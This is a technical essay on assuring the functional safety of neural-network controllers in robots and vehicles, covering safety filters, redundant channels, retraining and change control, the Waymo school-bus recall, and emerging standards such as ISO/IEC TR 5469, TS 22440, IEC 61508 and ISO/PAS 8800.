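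With the filter, the share of simulated runs in which the hazard was disturbed by more than a millimetre fell from 65.62 to 27.27 per cent. On a small real arm, contacts fell from 11 in 16 runs to 3 in 16. Perfect perception would not have prevented every collision, since giving the filter the hazard's exact shape and movement in one set of simulated runs lowered the collision rate only from 22.44 to 18.43 per cent. The filter doesn't guard the elbow or upper arm, and it doesn't account for the hazard's speed between updates.

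The filter also has no verified backup. When no command satisfies all its conditions, the robot carries out the network's original command, whereas a Simplex design would switch to a verified backup. The robot is therefore unprotected when the situation is most difficult. In six of 624 runs, the first network named the wrong object, and the filter guarded that object instead of the hazard.

Some hazards, such as a bag being about to spill, are hard to express in distances and speeds. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) studies a robot that must move a bag without spilling it. The robot's safety filter relies on a neural world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change after each action. Without the filter, the robot always spilled the bag. The filter can reduce such accidents, but engineers can't check its safe region against a written rule because the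 region is learned from training.

For a car, the safe region is hard to define because it depends on other people's behaviour. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked car 5 metres ahead. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in time only if it is travelling below about 30 km/h, even if it reacts instantly. At 2 metres, the limit is about 19 km/h. If engineers include every such possibility in the rules, the car has to drive very slowly past each row of parked cars, but if they assume that nobody will step out, the safe region includes situations in which someone can die.

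### The cost of frequent interventions

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a filter can reduce the useful work a robot does. In its experiments, a real arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in the direct path. Without a filter, models trained on ordinary demonstrations drove the arm into the obstacle in every run. With a barrier filter, the arm had no collisions in 240 runs with familiar obstacles. By the zero-failure bound, this is consistent with a collision rate of up to about 1.2 per cent per run.

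These results look much better than Agarwal's, but the obstacles stood still and the filter had to protect only the end of the arm. The filter also pushed the arm into positions the models had never encountered in training. The model π₀.₅ then completed only 5 per cent of its tasks, and GR00T N1.5 completed 40 per cent. When the researchers replaced most of the ordinary demonstrations with ones that took varied paths, the models completed 65 to 90 per cent of tasks without a collision.

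The filter was still needed after this training. Without the filter, π₀.₅ models trained on the varied demonstrations hit the obstacle in 20 to 65 per cent of runs, depending on the training method and whether the obstacle was familiar.

Frequent interventions can also wear out the safety channel. If the contactor described earlier stops the robot once a minute instead of ten times a day, its dangerous failure rate rises from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and it needs replacing after less than two years of continuous running. The network's errors therefore affect the PFHD after all, although engineers can allow for this if they know how often the stops occur. Workers may also disable a safety device that keeps interrupting them.

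Switching later from the learned controller to the safety channel interrupts the learned controller less often. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports switching rules, tested on a model of a small power grid, that take control from a neural network only shortly before a violation becomes unavoidable. But switching later leaves less room for errors in the model.

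### A six-tonne robot with two safety layers

Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2025), in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, built a complete system of this type on a 6,000 kg wheeled robot for rough terrain. Two small neural networks, one for each side of the robot, convert the desired wheel speed into a motor command. Each has about 1,400 weights, calculated from the published layer sizes. Each network's training data was a million measurements taken at 1,000 per second, or about 17 minutes of driving.

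The first safety layer compares the actual wheel speed with the desired speed. If the error reaches a limit that tightens from 0.04 to 0.02 m/s, an adaptive controller replaces the networks for the rest of the run. This backup adjusts to disturbances and needs no model of the robot. It is less accurate, so the second layer has a higher error limit, which settles at about 0.04 m/s. If the error exceeds that limit, the robot shuts down.

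In the main test, the robot followed an S-shaped path for three minutes, and after 82 seconds the researchers raised the motor commands by 15 per cent. The left wheels were moving at about 0.15 m/s, so the disturbance corresponds to an error of roughly 0.022 m/s, just above the first limit. The adaptive controller took over and kept the error within the second limit until the end. In an earlier test, it had also handled an 8 per cent disturbance. None of the three experiments triggered the shutdown.

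The robot shows that the switch can work on a heavy machine, and the researchers also proved that the speed error stays bounded if the disturbances are bounded. But both layers monitor only wheel speed. If the robot drives towards a worker at exactly the desired speed, the error is zero and neither layer reacts. The robot would still need a scanner and a conventional stop.

The networks, the backup and both layers also use the same speed measurements. A sensor that reads 10 per cent too low would give all of them the wrong speed. Heydari Shahna and Mattila claim only that the design follows safety standards "to some extent", and they don't calculate a PFHD.

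Even a formally verified safety channel can share a sensor with the controller. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) gives a nuclear inspection robot a separate stop function and proves that the function's program meets the requirement that the robot stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The stop function uses the same lidar scans as the navigation software. If the lidar misses a glass door, the robot may drive into it without violating the requirement, which applies only to obstacles the robot detects.

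### Two networks instead of one

If a car's monitor needs a neural network, developers might use two networks and brake if either detects a pedestrian. Suppose each misses one pedestrian in 10,000, a probability of 10⁻⁴. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person with a probability of

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸.

Now suppose that 10 per cent of each network's misses have a common cause that affects both. The probability of a joint miss is then

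0.1 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.9 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 10⁻⁵.

The first term is more than a thousand times larger than the second. The pair is ten times better than a single network, but a thousand times worse than it would be if the two networks failed independently. A third network would hardly help if the common cause affected it too. The share of common causes would have to be at most 0.01 per cent to add no more than another 10⁻⁸. For pairs of contactors, the usual shares are 2 or 10 per cent.

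Independence is a reasonable starting assumption for parts that wear out, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that it does not immediately apply to design faults in software. The classic test is Knight and Leveson's 27-version experiment, mentioned earlier and published in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Programmers at two universities wrote the versions independently from one specification. More than one version failed on 1,255 of the million inputs, about ten times as many as independence would predict from the versions' individual failure rates.

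In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined why separately written programs failed on the same inputs. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs, because those cases were harder for everyone.

Hard inputs alone can produce the figure of 10⁻⁵. Suppose all the misses occur in one scene in 1,000, such as a pedestrian in front of a low sun, and each network misses one person in ten there. Each still misses one in 10,000 overall. Even if the two networks fail independently within those scenes, the probability of a joint miss is

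1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 10⁻⁵.

Networks trained separately can share such weaknesses. In Leet and colleagues' robot tests, all six general-purpose models rarely refused the same three dangerous tasks, such as putting a power bank in water, so a majority vote would almost always have approved them. The tests show that adding models doesn't necessarily add protection, though they didn't measure pedestrian detectors.

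Language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with this again. But the versions aren't necessarily independent, particularly if the same model writes all of them.

Different sensors make the two channels more diverse than different network weights do, because low sun can blind a camera without affecting a radar, though heavy rain may still degrade both. Developers can measure directly how often both channels miss the same pedestrian. But showing with 95 per cent confidence that this rate is below 10⁻⁸ per encounter takes 300 million encounters without a joint miss, so redundancy does not reduce the testing needed.

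### Splitting an ASIL between two elements

ISO 26262 allows developers to divide a demanding requirement between two redundant elements, a procedure called ASIL decomposition. For an ASIL D requirement, the permitted combinations are ASIL C with ASIL A, ASIL B with ASIL B, or ASIL D with ordinary quality management. Each element must meet the safety requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent. Developers must still integrate the elements according to ASIL D.

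Under ISO 26262, simply duplicating software is generally not enough to split an ASIL D requirement between two elements at ASIL B, because both copies contain the same systematic faults. Separately trained networks can still share training images, labelling mistakes and an incomplete representation of what pedestrians look like. The developers would have to analyse each of these as a possible common cause of failure. An ASIL sets the rigour of the development work, so the split does not come from multiplying two ASIL B failure probabilities to reach an ASIL D one.

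The separate safety channel corresponds to combining ASIL D with quality management. The learned controller needs only ordinary quality management, while the monitor and its backup must meet the whole safety requirement. This works well for limits on speed or steering angle, which conventional software can check. But to prevent collisions with pedestrians, the monitor must detect them to ASIL D, and no one has a complete specification for pedestrian detection.

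## A design that stays as it was assessed

All the evidence described so far, whether a review, a proof or a million test hours, applies only to the code and weights that were assessed, but developers keep changing both. The standards allow changes as long as engineers can work out what each change affects.

### Change control and "proven in use"

Configuration control means keeping an exact record of which versions of the code, hardware and documents make up a system, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Learned controllers meet this requirement easily because their weights are stored in a file, and a checksum (a short number calculated from the file's contents) reveals any change to it.

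Change impact analysis is the harder requirement. Before engineers modify a safety system, IEC 61508 requires them to determine which parts the change affects and whether the hazard analysis still holds. They then redo the work from the earliest affected step of the V-model. They reverify the changed module, then the other modules it affects, and at the higher SILs they may have to revalidate the whole system. Change impact analysis saves effort only if the change is local. If someone shortens the time limit in the blade cover's program, a reviewer can search for every line that uses it.

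IEC 61508 also offers a route called "proven in use" for existing components that were not developed to the standard. Developers must show from operating records that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for the required SIL. The component must have a narrow, clearly specified function, and its earlier conditions of use must be close to the new ones. For software, an annex gives the required number of failure-free hours (about 3 million for SIL 2), which matches the zero-failure bound. The record counts only for a specific configuration. If the manufacturer modifies the component, engineers must analyse the modification like any other.

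### Why the effects of retraining are not local

Suppose engineers retrain a pedestrian detector on one additional picture, of a person in a wheelchair. Training moves the weights a small step of size η against g, the gradient of the error on that picture, so θ becomes θ − ηg. For any other image x, the detector's output f(x; θ) then changes by approximately

−η g · ∇f(x; θ),

where ∇f(x; θ) measures how sensitive the output for x is to each weight. The change is zero only if the product happens to cancel out or the two images depend on entirely different weights. Engineers can calculate the change for every image they have, but not for the images the car will meet next year.

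Even retraining on identical data can change a model's behaviour. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, so that test alone would not have revealed that their accuracy varied much more on some distorted images, such as pixelated ones.

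An update can also introduce errors that don't show up in an average. Suppose the old detector misses 100 of 10,000 people in a test and the new one misses 80. The new version may have corrected 50 of the old misses and added 30 new ones. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Yan and colleagues call these new errors negative flips and reduce them by training the new network to stay close to the old one on images that the old one classified correctly. This makes negative flips less common but can't rule them out outside the test set.

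A controller's ability to handle rare situations is the easiest to lose unnoticed. If a car makes an error in one of every 1,000 situations, and one situation in 100,000 involves a stopped school bus, its error rate at school buses could rise from one in 1,000 to one in two while its overall error rate rose by only about half a per cent, from 1 to 1.005 errors per 1,000 situations. A 1 per cent reduction in errors everywhere else would more than offset this rise.

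### Frozen networks, batch updates and learning in operation

How badly the assumption fails depends on when the controller learns. If the developers freeze the network after training, the assumption holds for the controller, because the weights in use are the ones that were assessed. The evidence from that assessment may still stop being representative if the robot's surroundings change.

Many developers update their networks in batches. Each release is frozen while it runs, so assessors have a fixed network to examine, but with every new release they have to decide again how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

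A controller that learns in operation has no fixed version to assess. Two robots that leave the factory with identical weights may behave differently a month later, and operating hours from one may not count as evidence for the other. Assessors can examine only the learning procedure and any limits engineers have placed around it.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

A batch update to Waymo's robotaxis caused a fault where few reviewers would look. Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, the software sometimes classified a car waiting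 for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path.

The feature that moved the cars was old, and the problem appeared only after Waymo changed a different function. To foresee it, an engineer analysing the new prediction method would have needed to consider a rule about making way for buses. Waymo did not state in the report whether the change involved retraining, so the case is evidence about updates to a partly learned system, not about retraining alone.

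| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deployed the August release widely. |
| 22 September | A car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus, then drove on. Waymo later identified this as the first known case. |
| 17 October | NHTSA opened an investigation after an incident in Atlanta. |
| 30 October | Waymo decided to send out a correction outside its normal release schedule. |
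| 5–17 November | Waymo installed the correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles. |
| 10 December | Waymo filed the recall report. |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. |

According to NHTSA, the car in the Atlanta incident first stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and past its stop arm, near children who were getting off. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

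The violations continued after the correction. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin school district counted five between a letter from Waymo dated 5 November and the district's reply on 20 November. Some of these cars may not have had the new software yet, so the later count is better evidence. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cites 19 documented incidents as of late November, and the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January. Waymo spent four hours in early December testing two of its cars with seven of the district's buses, and two or three more violations followed.

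At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The November correction may have worked as intended in this case, but removing one cause of a dangerous behaviour doesn't establish that the behaviour has stopped.

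Neither federal agency has reached a final finding. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB added a 25 March incident to its investigation, which the agency still listed as open in September 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. NHTSA closed its first investigation in favour of the new inquiry, called a recall query, which covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's blog summary of the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, but that the total is confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

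Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Austin's school district records just over 7,000 cases a year, and five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer expresses confidence that its cars are safer around school buses than people are. To check this, investigators would need to know how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered. Even if the claim is true, the August release made the cars worse around school buses than they had been before.

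### What the rules require

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA doesn't approve software releases in advance, so it investigated only after the cars had passed the buses. Countries that apply UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, check the manufacturer's update process beforehand. The manufacturer must have a software update management system, which an authority certifies for up to three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether the update affects any approved system, adds or alters functions, or affects anything else needed for safe operation. If the update affects an approval, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority. Identification numbers link each vehicle's software to the approvals that depend on it.

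Regulation 156 makes change impact analysis a legal duty, but it doesn't make the analysis easier. A manufacturer would readily recognise that a new prediction method affects an automated driving system. It would be harder to recognise that the method affects how the system responds to stopped school buses, and the regulation contains no test for that.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" to involve an independent assessment body rather than simply declare that they comply. The same requirement applies to machines with such systems built in, but only for those systems.

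It is debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a network frozen after training, because its behaviour came from machine learning but it no longer evolves. A manufacturer who reads the term narrowly could avoid the independent assessment for a camera system that uses a frozen network to stop a robot arm.

The regulation also limits what a machine may learn. In the risk assessment, the manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions and cover hazards from foreseeable changes in the machine's behaviour. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if this could lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must log each version of safety software installed after its sale and keep the record for five years after that installation.

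A ban on dangerous changes helps only if someone can tell which changes are dangerous, and nobody can do this reliably for changes to a network's weights. Manufacturers can show compliance more convincingly by using a separate safety channel, because its limits stay the same even if the network changes every night.

### How much old evidence counts for a new version

The strictest rule is to count none of the test hours from earlier versions of the controller, so testing starts again from zero with each release. This is safe but wasteful, because a version with one small correction probably resembles its predecessor. Counting the old hours in full would assume that retraining never makes anything worse.

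*On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (2020), by Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, examines the ground between these two answers. Its method combines the old system's record with the assessor's confidence that the new system is an improvement. A simple bound shows why that confidence matters so much. Suppose assessors are 95 per cent confident that the old version meets its limit and 90 per cent confident that the new one fails no more often. In the worst case, the two doubts add up:

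5% + 10% = 15%,

which leaves 85 per cent confidence in the new version. The doubts keep adding up with each further release. After nine such updates, only 5 per cent confidence remains. To keep the total doubt to 10 per cent over 50 releases, assessors could allow only 0.1 per cent doubt for each one.

Test results alone can hardly justify 99.9 per cent confidence that a retrained network is no worse. "No worse" also refers only to the overall failure rate, so a new version could qualify even if it hit fewer cyclists but passed more stopped school buses. The necessary confidence is realistic, however, if a separate safety channel stays unchanged and still meets its conditions.

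### Continuous reassessment

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose that assessors certify a region of acceptable behaviour, B, instead of a single version. If S(t) is the state of the system at time t, its deviation is the distance to the nearest point of that region:

Δ(t) = inf ‖S(t) − b‖, taken over all b in B.

The deviation is zero inside the region. Outside it, the system remains compliant only within an agreed margin, beyond which the operator must respond as decided beforehand. Eide and Holt apply this to the model, its abilities, its performance in operation and its environment. If the system has drifted, it loses some of its permissions. If the environment has changed but the system has not, the certificate no longer fits the environment, so the operator must have the system recertified or revise its operational design domain.

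Restrictions take effect automatically, while extending a robot's permissions requires human review. Eide and Holt reason that an unnecessary restriction is easy to reverse, unlike an injury. For networks that keep learning, they propose approving a range of changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some medical software. Any confirmed failure must also be included as a test scenario when the system is recertified.

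In Waymo's case, an automatic restriction might have taken cars off the road while school buses run. The Austin school district asked Waymo in November 2025 to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Waymo disagreed.

Eide and Holt acknowledge that no one can measure Δ(t) directly. Operators would have to monitor substitutes, such as error rates, and the proposal gives no thresholds and reports no trials on real or simulated robots. A rise in school-bus violations would trigger a response only if someone had already decided to count them separately. The method could shorten the time between a regression and a response, but it still needs a good list of hazards, and people may be exposed to the new behaviour before operators detect the deviation.

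Such monitoring also has a legal basis in the EU, where the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the systems' compliance throughout their lifetime. However, Eide and Holt note that the EU has deferred some of the high-risk obligations.

### Fast updates as a safety benefit

Developers can reply that a design that never changes keeps its faults. Waymo corrected more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, without waiting for owners to bring them to a garage. A rule that required years of new testing before every release would leave known dangers on the road while the testing went on.

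This is a strong argument for updates that restrict what a car does. When Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and changed its maps while it worked on a permanent repair. All affected vehicles had this interim update by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA. Engineers can check such a restriction fairly easily, because a car that stays away from a flooded road doesn't need to recognise the water.

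Updates that change how the car drives are different because the same fast channel can spread a new fault to the whole fleet. The August release reached most of Waymo's cars within about a month, and Waymo finished rolling out the correction eight weeks after the first known violation.

Fast corrections may also fail to fix the problem. In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated all its driverless cars between 16 and 29 June, and began to return to freeways on 25 June. In November, California barred the cars from freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway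 driving nationwide and filed another recall, for cars that enter closed lanes. Waymo was still developing the remedy and reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

Regulators could therefore let companies impose restrictions immediately but require new evidence before the companies lift them. Under that rule, Waymo would have had to show that its new software handled closed lanes, not only install it, before returning to freeways in June.

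## What the new AI safety standards change

Until recently, functional safety standards offered little help to developers who wanted to use a neural network in a safety function. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) cites two tables in part 3 of IEC 61508:2010 that list AI as "not recommended" at SIL 2 or above. The concern is that AI may make it harder to produce software that is correct, understandable, predictable and testable. The entry is for AI that corrects faults, but the paper interprets it as covering AI in general and finds related standards for railways, process plants and machinery just as strict. ISO 26262 doesn't mention AI, so it doesn't discourage its use.

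ISO and IEC have published a report on AI in safety functions. They are now turning it into requirements and revising IEC 61508 to refer to both the report and the requirements. Road vehicles have a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800.

### Classes and usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, sorts AI by how well existing safety methods fit the technology and by how close the AI is to the safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged. The fit with existing methods determines the technology class:

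- Class I: developers can build and review the AI with existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: those standards are not fully sufficient, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: nobody knows a set of methods that would achieve it.

One product can contain components from several classes. The software library that multiplies a network's weights is ordinary code and belongs to class I, while the trained model that runs on it is more likely to be class II or III.

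The usage level describes the AI's role:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A network that detects people and stops a robot |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | AI that looks for faults in the system |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that writes code for an automatic stop |
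| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions possible | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | AI that changes how often the safety system has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | AI in a sealed-off part of the computer |

Existing standards are enough for class I at every level, and for any class at level D, even for a network that keeps learning in operation. At levels A1 to C, class II needs additional methods and class III has no known solution. The scheme does not distinguish between integrity levels, so a class II network gets the same entry whether its function needs SIL 1 or SIL 4.

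### Three examples

TR 5469 allows a trained model into class I if engineers can analyse and verify its parameters after training. A small network that calculates a car's stopping distance from its speed and the road's friction could qualify if a tool proves that its output is accurate enough over the full range of both inputs. The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft fit class II better, because the properties specified for them are incomplete and the networks violate some of them.

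An annex to TR 5469 puts a car's pedestrian-detection camera network at level A1 and in class II. It gives the same level and class to a network that estimates distances for a warehouse robot's protective stop. The annex specifies a pedestrian's appearance through requirements for the data, such as which weather and road types the images must include. In its example labelling policy, two people label each image independently and a third labels a random 10 per cent.

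These are sensible quality controls, but the annex sets no thresholds for them. By definition, class II requires methods that reduce the risk enough. The annex bases its class II classification on the availability of methods, which is much easier to show. A developer could use the same reasoning to move almost any network out of class III.

A vision-language-action model belongs at level A1 if people's safety depends on it. Class III then seems more plausible, because nobody can list the hazards of every possible request, and nobody has shown that the failure rate is acceptable.

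TR 5469 gives AI that changes the demand on a safety system as an example of level C. A model that keeps moving the arm too close to people does this even when a conventional stop protects them. On a strict reading, the model would then be level C, and a class III model would have no accepted route even behind a conventional stop, which is the arrangement most robot makers use. Level D seems more reasonable if engineers have designed the stop for the highest demand the model could create, including the wear on its contactors.

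The same doubt affects a published example. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents AI designed for refuelling ships with hydrogen. The AI estimates the size of a leak and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before the concentration becomes flammable. If it does become flammable, a conventional shutdown system closes the valves. The paper puts the AI at level D because the shutdown system works without it. But the forecasts are meant to make shutdowns rarer, which points to level C, where the AI would need additional methods and could not learn in operation.

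### What TR 5469 does with the seven assumptions

| Assumption | Treatment in TR 5469 |
|---|---|
| Complete specification | Replaced for learned parts by the training data and the training objective |
| Harm comes only from faults | Relaxed: developers also look for gaps in the data and changes in the surroundings |
| Hazards listed in advance | Kept: the data requirements start from the hazard analysis |
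| Demonstrable failure rate | Kept: target rates and confidence levels determine the amount of testing |
| Safe state without the controller | Kept as one option: a conventional backup, such as cutting the power |
| Independent channels | Kept: if a monitor also uses AI, developers have to consider how independent it is |
| Fixed design | Kept at levels A1 to C, dropped at level D |

The largest change is the replacement of the specification. Testers check the data in four ways:

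1. Every hazardous scenario from the hazard analysis has matching data.
2. The test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk.
3. There are enough sufficiently different examples of each situation.
4. The network's answers stay stable under variations that a person would treat as the same case.

Checking every combination of conditions is usually impossible, so another annex suggests pairwise coverage, in which every pair of values appears at least once, for risks of medium importance. Suppose testers describe street scenes by ten attributes, such as weather, lighting and clothing, with four values each. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations, but only 45 × 16 = 720 pairs of values. Each image contains 45 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen images can include them all. A set that small could easily miss a danger that arises only when three conditions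 occur together, such as dark clothing, rain and glare. For more serious risks, the annex mentions the stricter option of covering every group of three values, of which there are 120 × 64 = 7,680. Covering more combinations still doesn't supply data for a hazard missing from the list.

TR 5469 also reviews the software methods in IEC 61508 and rates most of them as applicable to AI. It describes formal proof as hardly possible for a whole AI system, and coding rules as better suited to the supporting libraries than to the model. It rates traceability as applicable, even though it elsewhere calls the lack of a prior specification a significant problem for verification.

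### ISO/IEC TS 22440

TR 5469 gives advice and contains no requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out. Its planned successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will have three parts: requirements, guidance and examples of application. According to BSI, a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it, and it will have the same scope as TR 5469. According to *Artificial intelligence*, DIN's project page for part 1, developers are to use the requirements together with the applicable functional safety standards. TS 22440 will therefore supplement IEC 61508, not replace it.

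ISO/IEC registered the TS 22440 project in May 2024. The comment period on the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and in October Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft under development. Because its scope is unchanged, it will probably treat the seven assumptions much as TR 5469 does. The most useful addition would be a test for whether the additional methods for class II are sufficient, preferably one that depends on the integrity level.

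### The third edition of IEC 61508

The 2025 draft of part 1 brings AI into the parent standard's scope for the first time. In the draft that BSI released for comment, the standard applies on its own to class I software and in combination with TS 22440 to class II software. The draft contains no rule for class III software, but a note allows safety integrity levels for hardware that runs software of any class.

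The draft of part 3, on software, was less clear. The corresponding clause in BSI's version applies the standard to class I and then lists classes II and III without a verb or a condition. A reader could conclude that the standard covers all three, which would contradict part 1.

Voting on the final draft of part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC's catalogue entry lists no result. The draft's list of changes still includes a clarification of scope on AI and software technology classes, so the scheme survived in some form, but the list doesn't show whether the condition for class II did. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. If IEC publishes the new edition before TS 22440 is finished, developers of class II software will have to combine it with TS 22440's unfinished requirements.

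For the other assumptions, the new edition mostly tightens the existing approach. IEC has added requirements for regression testing, in which developers repeat earlier tests after a change to check that nothing has become worse. It has also revised the annex on the "proven in use" route, adding explanations and examples. Both changes support the assumption of a fixed design. Regression tests make it easier to notice when an update has undermined earlier evidence, although they can detect only errors for which someone has written a test.

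### What the silence on class III means in practice

Leaving out class III software does not ban it. But a developer who puts such software in a safety function has no basis in the 2025 draft for claiming that the software conforms to IEC 61508. There are three ways round this:

- Keep the software out of the safety function, with a conventional stop to protect people.
- Argue that it belongs to class II, by listing additional methods.
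- Build a safety case on another basis, such as UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products.

The boundary between class II and class III therefore matters a lot, although no measurement defines it. IEC won't settle individual cases because it leaves attesting conformity to independent certification bodies, according to the foreword to the draft of part 4. One body may accept a list of methods that another rejects.

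The note on hardware could also mislead buyers. Suppose a SIL 3 computer has 10⁻⁸ dangerous hardware failures per hour and runs a detector that misses one person in 10,000. If the robot meets one person an hour, the detector misses an average of 10⁻⁴ people per hour, which is 10,000 times the computer's failure rate. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise SIL 3 hardware for AI, but the SIL would describe only the smaller risk.

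### ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue faster than a full standard. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes the specification's lifecycle as an extension of the V-model in ISO 26262. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers begin the assurance argument and define the safety requirements for the AI, then prepare the data, develop the model and test it. They repeat these steps as they learn more, including after the vehicle goes on sale.

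The vehicle's design assigns functions and safety requirements to the AI system. Other requirements come from a definition of the inputs the AI will meet, desired properties such as robustness, and safety analyses. Developers also add requirements when they discover functional insufficiencies in operation. If a car in service drives past a stopped school bus, for example, they could require better recognition of flashing red lights and then collect images to train and test the AI.

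The assurance argument is a safety case for the AI system. Under ISO/PAS 8800, work on it continues for the system's entire life, according to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025). A developer who starts the argument early can find out which evidence it needs before collecting data, and can revise it when an update or an accident undermines a claim.

Developers use ISO/PAS 8800 together with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) shows how to divide the work between the standards for an AI system that estimates the charge left in a car's battery. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its model, and ISO 26262 covers the rest of the battery's electronics. The paper leaves out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors, but a pedestrian detector would need all three standards.

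Used alone, ISO 26262 relies on a complete specification, which ISO/PAS 8800 replaces with requirements for inputs and data. ISO/PAS 8800 also drops the assumption that harm comes only from faults. It relaxes the assumption that hazards can be listed in advance, because new insufficiencies feed back into the requirements. It still assumes that someone can state and demonstrate an acceptable error rate.

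*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how BMW developed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. The paper criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that developers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its AI components. The older standards don't explain how to do this for a car that cannot rely on its driver.

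In a lane-keeping assistant, a simple limiter can prevent violent steering, and an attentive driver can correct a gentle drift out of the lane. Developers might therefore accept one drift per 1,000 hours, a rate they can check with road tests. Without an attentive driver, the perception system has to be far more reliable, and its permitted error rate depends on how often dangerous situations arise and how well other sensors compensate.

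*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in vehicles and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour matches what people intend. The paper's other main concern is delay, since a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres while it waits one second for a steering command. Vision-language-action models usually build on language models, so they are likely to have both problems.

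### Which documents are binding

| Document | State in early December 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published | Advice only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development | None yet; will contain requirements |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Final vote closed, no result listed | None yet; the 2010 edition still applies |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | Requirements for anyone who claims to follow it |

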